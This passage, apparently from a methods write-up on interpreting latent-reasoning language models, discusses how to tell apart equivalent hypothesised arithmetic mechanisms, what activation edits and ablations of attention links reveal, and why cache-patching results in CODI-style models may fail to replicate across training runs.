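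| Both factors | Multiply them, then subtract 5 | $3 \times 4 - 5 = 7$ | $2 \times 9 - 5 = 13$ |
| The finished answer and the number given away | Add them, then subtract 5 | $7 + 5 - 5 = 7$ | $16 + 2 - 5 = 13$ |

The three mechanisms give the same result for every possible pair, so testing more pairs wouldn't distinguish between them. The last mechanism seems roundabout, but Merin found the same ambiguity in the looped model Ouro-1.4B on problems of the form $a + b - c$, where a signal for $a + b$ looked the same as a signal for the finished answer with $c$ added back.

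Editing part of the state could separate them. If the state holds the two factors in different directions, replacing only the second with 9 would give $3 \times 9 - 5 = 22$. Failing to find such directions would be weaker evidence, because the model might store the factors in a form that the search misses.

Similar results can also come from different routes through the network. In Shih and colleagues' quaternion model, blocking a single attention link removed 94% of the edit's effect. In the dihedral model, blocking any single component removed at most about 24%, and blocking four links together removed 68.7%.

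A clear result in one model may not hold for another trained in the same way. Ding and colleagues trained three new CODI-style GPT-2 models, which solved 94–99% of the test problems. Replacing cached values in two particular layers transferred the donor's answer in 88–91% of cases in the original model, but in only 5–14% in the new ones. In an eight-billion-parameter model tested on the same kind of problem, replacing the cache at the latent positions never transferred the answer, while replacing the question's cache always did. An experimenter who gets result A should therefore repeat the test on at least one more training run before making a claim about CODI in general.
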